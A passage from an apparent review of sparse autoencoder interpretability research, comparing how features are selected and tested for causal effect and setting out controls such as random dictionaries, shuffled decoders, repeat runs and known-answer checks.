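Choosing features by their activations can also go wrong because the score is too simple. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) examined four activation scores on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, including the difference in average activation and the difference in firing frequency. When they steered with the top k features together, success generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell as k increased from 100 to 1,500.

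They also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these sets steered the model better than the top 100 did. This shows that the order within this part of the ranking isn't reliable, though it wouldn't be surprising for a few draws to do better by chance.

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to feature splitting, since only some of the features that share a concept may score highly. Their remedy adds features whose decoder directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones, giving less weight to weaker matches and keeping the total at k. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, score and task, but only by 1.4 percentage points on average, with a range of 0.02 to 4.5. The experiment doesn't include features chosen by their effects.

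A larger difference between activation scores appears in robot control. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They used the path of the robot's arm to find key moments, such as when it grasps or releases an object, and then looked for features whose activation spiked, rose or fell at those moments. Two other rankings used a feature's average activation, either around the key moments or over the whole task.

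Researchers ranked features of the OpenVLA model in several ways, then zeroed the top five under each ranking, one at a time, in the last layer they examined. Without edits, the model succeeded on 68.0% of simulated tasks. Zeroing the features that changed at key moments lowered the success rate by an average of 19.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 and 4.5 points for the two rankings that favored high average activation. Zeroing random features raised it by 0.7 points. All three main rankings use only activations, so the choice of fingerprint can matter a lot even before anyone measures an effect.

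Jin and colleagues found no comparable advantage in a second model, π0.5. No ranking lowered success by more than 2.8 points in the part that processes images and language, while every ranking except the random one lowered it by at least 81 points in the part that produces movements. The effects were too small in the first part and too large in the second to distinguish a good ranking from a slightly worse one.

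### Features that predict a label or an error

Sophisticated attribution methods can also mislead if they explain a different model from the one being tested. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features of GPT-2 small. They scored the features with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution across combinations of the others. The scores therefore describe the classifier, but the test measured whether steering with a feature changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

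For the simpler classifier, SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the steering effects over 116 features, but −0.05 with their direction. The classifier's plain weights correlated more strongly with direction (0.41) than with size (0.10). A score that identifies influential features may therefore not show the direction of their effects. For the more complex classifier, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another fairly well (0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the steering effects, so agreement between methods isn't good evidence that they are right.

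Among features active on a sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence were better than averages over many sentences at predicting the direction of an ablation's effect, but not its size. For the simpler classifier, the correlations with effect size were 0.20 for sentence-level scores and 0.29 for averages. When inactive features were included, the correlations were 0.41 and −0.27. That comparison can favor sentence-level scores because they can reflect whether a feature is inactive on the sentence, in which case ablating it has no effect there.

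Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment in a known way. When they inserted an emotional clause, the attribution scores identified the features whose activation had changed, with a ROC-AUC of 0.79, well above chance. When they deleted an emotional word, the ROC-AUC was 0.52, close to chance. This test measures whether the scores detect changes in activation, which is easier than detecting which features affect the output.

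In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predicted wrong answers in two small Gemma 3 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They discarded features that seemed to track formatting, topic or the position of the right option. They then kept only those whose decoder directions favoured one answer letter over another, so the selection was partly based on effects. They edited the remaining 55 features one at a time and measured how much each edit changed the gap between the right letter's logit and the strongest wrong letter's, ignoring the direction of the change.

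| Where the edit applies | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The selected features had larger effects in the question and options, but smaller ones at the last token. In the question and options, they corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. But of the 41,280 edits there, 35 corrected a wrong answer and 36 made a correct answer wrong.

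Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false answers. Editing these features at the last token changed the logit difference by 1.76, over seven times as much as editing random features there, but corrected errors no more reliably. Of the HalluSAE features, 95.5% failed the check for formatting and similar artefacts. The median one fired on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the other two groups, so the test compared features for common patterns with features for much rarer ones.

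### The comparisons side by side

The tests use different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Selection scores | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Gradient or activation contrast | Ablating up to ten features | Gradient ahead by 0.72 standard deviations |
| Guo and colleagues | Gradient or FDFI | Ablating up to ten features | No clear winner; gradient ahead by 0.49, interval −0.18 to 1.44 |
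| Tiwari and colleagues | Both rankings or closeness to the probe | Ablating 16 features | Both rankings, with 12.1% of answers flipped against 6.8% |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Learned mask or both rankings | Ablating 16 features | Mask, 17.6% against 12.1% |
| Arad and colleagues | Output score or no filter | Steering on AxBench | Output score, 0.546 against 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.470 against 0.387 at layer 31 |
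| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Attribution difference or activation difference | Steering with each of the top 100 | Attribution, with more effective features and a larger average effect |
| Liu and colleagues | Activation score with or without neighbours | Steering with k features together | Neighbours, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points |
| Jin and colleagues | Change at key moments or average activation | Zeroing single features in OpenVLA | Change at key moments, with a drop of 19.2 points against 4.2 and 4.5 |
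| Xie and Al-Moubayed | SHAP or classifier weights | Correlation with steering effects | SHAP for size, 0.26 against 0.10; weights for direction, 0.41 against −0.05 |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Filtered error predictors or random features | Editing single features | Predictors on the question and options, 0.187 against 0.146; random at the last token, 0.237 against 0.154 |

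## Checking the tests against known answers, random baselines and repeat runs

The comparisons so far assume that the tests work. Researchers can check a test by running it on a case where they already know the right answer, running it on a dictionary that should fail, or repeating it to see whether the result changes.

### Matches that never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes Mohamed Abdessalem Bal's known-answer check, which uses a tiny network trained to compress 32 known features into an eight-dimensional activation and reconstruct them. The network learned to represent 22 of the features and dropped the ten that counted least towards its training loss. Bal trained two 128-feature autoencoders on the activations, a good one with four active features per input and a deliberately weak one with about 13.

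For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the autoencoder feature with the closest decoder direction. Bal then gave the network inputs containing only that true feature, ablated the match, and divided the drop in the true feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. The median ratio was about 169 in the good autoencoder. It was zero in the weak one because 17 of the 22 matches never fired.

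These 17 are 77% of all 22 closest matches, most of which fell short of the standard cosine threshold of 0.90. The paper's abstract wrongly describes them as 77% of the features that passed the threshold. When Bal later retrained the weak autoencoder with the same settings but fully deterministic software, 18 of the 22 matches passed, and three of those 18 (17%) never fired. The two runs differ so much that neither figure is a good estimate of how often this happens in weak autoencoders. In both versions of the good autoencoder, two of the 22 matches (9%) never fired, even though their cosines were above 0.999.

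An autoencoder feature can count as a perfect match for a true feature and still not fire when that true feature is present. This can happen when two true features point in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If an autoencoder feature's encoder and decoder both point along (1, 0), its cosine is 1 with the first true feature and −1 with the second. Bal's matching ignores the sign, so the autoencoder feature counts as a perfect match for both. But when only the second true feature is present, at strength 2, the encoder computes −2, which ReLU turns into zero.

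Both failures in the good autoencoder were of this kind. One of its features fired on every input containing true feature 1 and on no input containing the opposite feature, number 8, so ablating it did nothing to feature 8. But subtracting its direction raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. An experimenter could steer feature 8 with this autoencoder feature but could learn nothing about feature 8 by ablating it.

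These failures may come more from the matching rule than from the autoencoder. If the autoencoder reconstructs feature 8 at all, it must do so with other features, and a matching rule that accounted for sign might have found one of them.

A match can also fail because the autoencoder keeps only its largest values. Suppose it keeps one value per input, and a true feature points along (1, 0). One autoencoder feature points in exactly that direction, but the encoder gives it a value of 0.5. Another points along (0.9, 0.44) and gets 0.8. The autoencoder always keeps the second value, so the feature that matches perfectly never fires. Bal thinks this explains most of the original 17 failures.

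Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with 16 prompts each. The true concept directions are unknown in this model, so Bal estimated them from differences in average activation and lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching feature that passed the threshold, and one of those features never fired. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so being the closest match is weak evidence that a feature represents a particular concept.

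This is a small study by one author, with one training run per autoencoder in the later version. It shows that a near-perfect match can be causally inert, but not how common this is in large models.

### Features that track a rule without affecting it

An earlier known-answer check used artificial languages, whose rules determine what the model has to track. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon and colleagues trained small language models on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simplified English grammar.

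In the arithmetic language, operators come before their numbers, so the model has to track how many more expressions it needs. One autoencoder feature fired exactly when one more was needed. If the model used this feature to decide when to stop, fixing its value should have changed how many expressions the model wrote. Menon and colleagues set the feature to zero, to its largest observed value and to the negative of that value. In four examples that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model wrote the correct number every time. Setting an adjective feature in the English grammar to any of the values they tried also had essentially no effect.

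Ablation alone can miss a redundant feature, such as the plural-noun feature in the toy model, but Menon and colleagues set features to high values as well as to zero. Those features could still belong to a group that affects the output only when its members change together.

Their proposed remedy is to add a term to the autoencoder's training loss. Let g(z) be the logits that the model produces from feature values z. For each token, they find the token in the same sequence with the most similar feature values, z′, and draw a random λ between 0 and 1. The extra term is the mean squared difference between

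g(λz + (1 − λ)z′) and λg(z) + (1 − λ)g(z′)

The term is small if mixing the feature values of two tokens mixes their outputs in the same proportions. With this term, the English autoencoders learned features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected. For example, raising the adjective feature made nouns more likely. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the edits had a substantial effect.

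The method found no such features for nouns, or in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues point out that the extra term rewards g for being close to linear. In their grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, so the model can predict the next word from the adjective alone. Predicting what follows a noun requires attention, a much less linear operation, because it depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The extra term is also zero for a feature that changes nothing, so it encourages simple effects, whether or not they are large or important.

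### Whether a good dictionary gets a good score

Known answers can also show whether a score rises with dictionary quality. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. The directions the autoencoders missed were mainly those that were rarely active.

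Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a similar check on SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders. Two of these tests ablate features and measure the effect on a probe instead of on the model's own output:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe for, say, profession, trained on data in which profession always goes with gender. It ablates the N features most associated with gender and measures how much the probe's accuracy on unbiased data improves.
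- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the N features that matter most to the probe for one class. It measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the probes for other classes.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features and measured how closely their decoder directions matched the true feature directions. The table gives the rank correlation between this measure and each score, for tasks about features common enough that the autoencoders should learn them.

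| Test | Few features used | Many features used |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 0.70 (1 feature) | 0.49 (16 features) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 features) | 0.60 (500 features) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10 features) | −0.64 (500 features) |

With ten features, the usual setting, TPP scores were unrelated to quality. SCR scores tracked quality well at that setting, but with 500 features the better autoencoders tended to score lower. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true directions and values, but 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than it on SCR with ten features.

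A likely reason is that SCR fixes the number of features to ablate. If a perfect dictionary represents gender with a single feature, ablating ten removes nine that represent something else. A worse dictionary may spread gender over ten features, so the same ablation removes less unrelated information. Rankings based on a fixed number of ablations can have this problem in any model, so it is safer to report results for several numbers of ablated features.

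### Partly random dictionaries

A test for learned features should give a clearly lower score to a dictionary that hasn't learned them. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder directions fixed at random values. The third could adjust its decoder directions during training, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

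The table shows results for one type of autoencoder, averaged over three training runs. Probing accuracy uses only the feature with the largest activation contrast, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test involves learning which feature values to copy from one subject to another, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. Its score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other facts unchanged.

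| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's headline comparison picks the best handicapped version separately for each test. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability against the trained autoencoder's 0.90, 0.69 on probing against 0.72, and 0.73 on editing against 0.72. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can predict, from a short description of a feature, which texts activate it. The handicapped version that did best on probing scored only 0.554 on editing.

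The version with the top editing score is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8r + 0.6v, where r is the random start and v is a learned direction perpendicular to it. Every feature can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 limits the coefficient of v to 0.31. The editing score then fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, which is stronger evidence that scores on these tests depend little on how well the directions are learned.

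The right baseline also depends on what the test measures. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when features fire, so randomizing only the decoder doesn't handicap them much. A random encoder is the better control. Its probing score of 0.638 is about 62% of the way from guessing to the trained score. With more than 70,000 features, some will track a concept fairly well by luck, so an activation fingerprint needs to beat the best feature the same search finds with a random encoder.

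An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it fails to make the intended change but leaves every other fact alone. One handicapped autoencoder on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained version scored 0.527, so on that model the editing test barely separates a working autoencoder from a useless one.

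In statistical tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs of each, the remaining comparisons aren't good evidence that the dictionaries are equal.

Ablating a feature can change the output even if the feature's direction is random, so the change doesn't show that the feature is one of the model's own units. In a substitution test, a search picks the features that best reproduce an output, so a high score may come from the search. Running the same search on a random dictionary, like the one Makelov and colleagues used, shows how much of the score the search accounts for.

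### Shuffling the decoder

Chanin used a different control, which shuffles the decoder directions among the features. Every feature still fires exactly as before but has the wrong effect. Chanin applied this to a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and also built one with random weights, adjusted so that about as many features fired as in the published one.

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
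|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and interpretability scores didn't change, because neither test uses the decoder. They would be just as high for a dictionary whose "plural" feature pushed the model towards an unrelated word. SCR and editing scores collapsed, as they should. The editing scores fell below 0.5, which suggests that the edits damaged facts they were supposed to leave alone.

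The random weights still scored 0.744 on probing, where guessing gives 0.5. Without this baseline, a researcher might read a similar score as evidence of a mediocre but meaningful dictionary.

### Running the same test again

Many tests involve randomness, such as which examples train a probe. To measure this randomness, Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the 95% threshold is 2.78 times s√2, so two scores have to differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable.

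| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

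For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself. The editing test's overall score hardly varies, but success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone both vary a lot. The two must be moving in opposite directions and cancelling out. A researcher who wants to know whether features cause a particular change should look at the score for the intended change separately.

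The noise also matters for the comparison with partly random dictionaries, because Korznikov and colleagues scored interpretability in a single run on 200 features per autoencoder. In a smaller test with 200 features, Chanin found a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs, so a gap of 0.03 between two autoencoders could be noise.

Scores also vary when the autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed. Chanin trained four versions of an autoencoder that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each. Of 34 scores, only seven distinguished the versions better than chance, and four of those measure reconstruction. On several others, including TPP and SCR with ten features, a different version scored best with each seed, so training each version once would not have shown which setting was best.

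Chanin also checked whether different scores rank autoencoders in the same order. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 among four autoencoders with large design differences, and 0.08, or almost no agreement, among the four similar versions. For comparison, moving the last item in a ranking of four up to second place produces a ranking that has a correlation of 0.4 with the original.

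These two averages compare different tests, so they don't measure whether one test repeats its own result. Tests that measure different qualities can also disagree for good reasons. Disagreement between two versions of the same test is harder to justify, and on the similar autoencoders, probing with one feature and probing with ten had a correlation of −0.4. However, each correlation is based on only four autoencoders, all trained on one language model.

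### Controls for a credible test

A credible test of whether features causally matter needs most of the following:

- A count of how often each feature fires on the test inputs. Without it, nobody can tell a feature that has no effect from one that was never active. Collecting it takes a single pass through the encoder.
- The score with no features supplied, or with an edit that changes nothing. This shows how much of the result comes from the reconstruction error or the scoring formula.
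- Random features that match the chosen ones in number, firing rate and strength. The experimenter should edit them in the same way.
- A random dictionary that goes through the same search. The encoder should be random if the test measures firing, and the decoder should be random if it measures effects.
- A case that ought to pass, such as a planted feature or a dictionary of true directions. If it fails, the test is too strict or measures the wrong thing.
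- Separate prompts for choosing the features and for testing them.
- Repeated runs of the test and several training seeds, with the spread reported beside the difference. A new seed replaces many of the features, as the cross-seed ablations showed, so the researcher has to repeat the selection in each autoencoder.
- An edit that fits the claim. Ablation bears on what the model uses on a given input, and steering on what someone can make it do.
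- For a claim that the behaviour depends entirely on the chosen features, evidence that it has no other route. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that behaviour suppressed through SAE features can return while those features stay suppressed.
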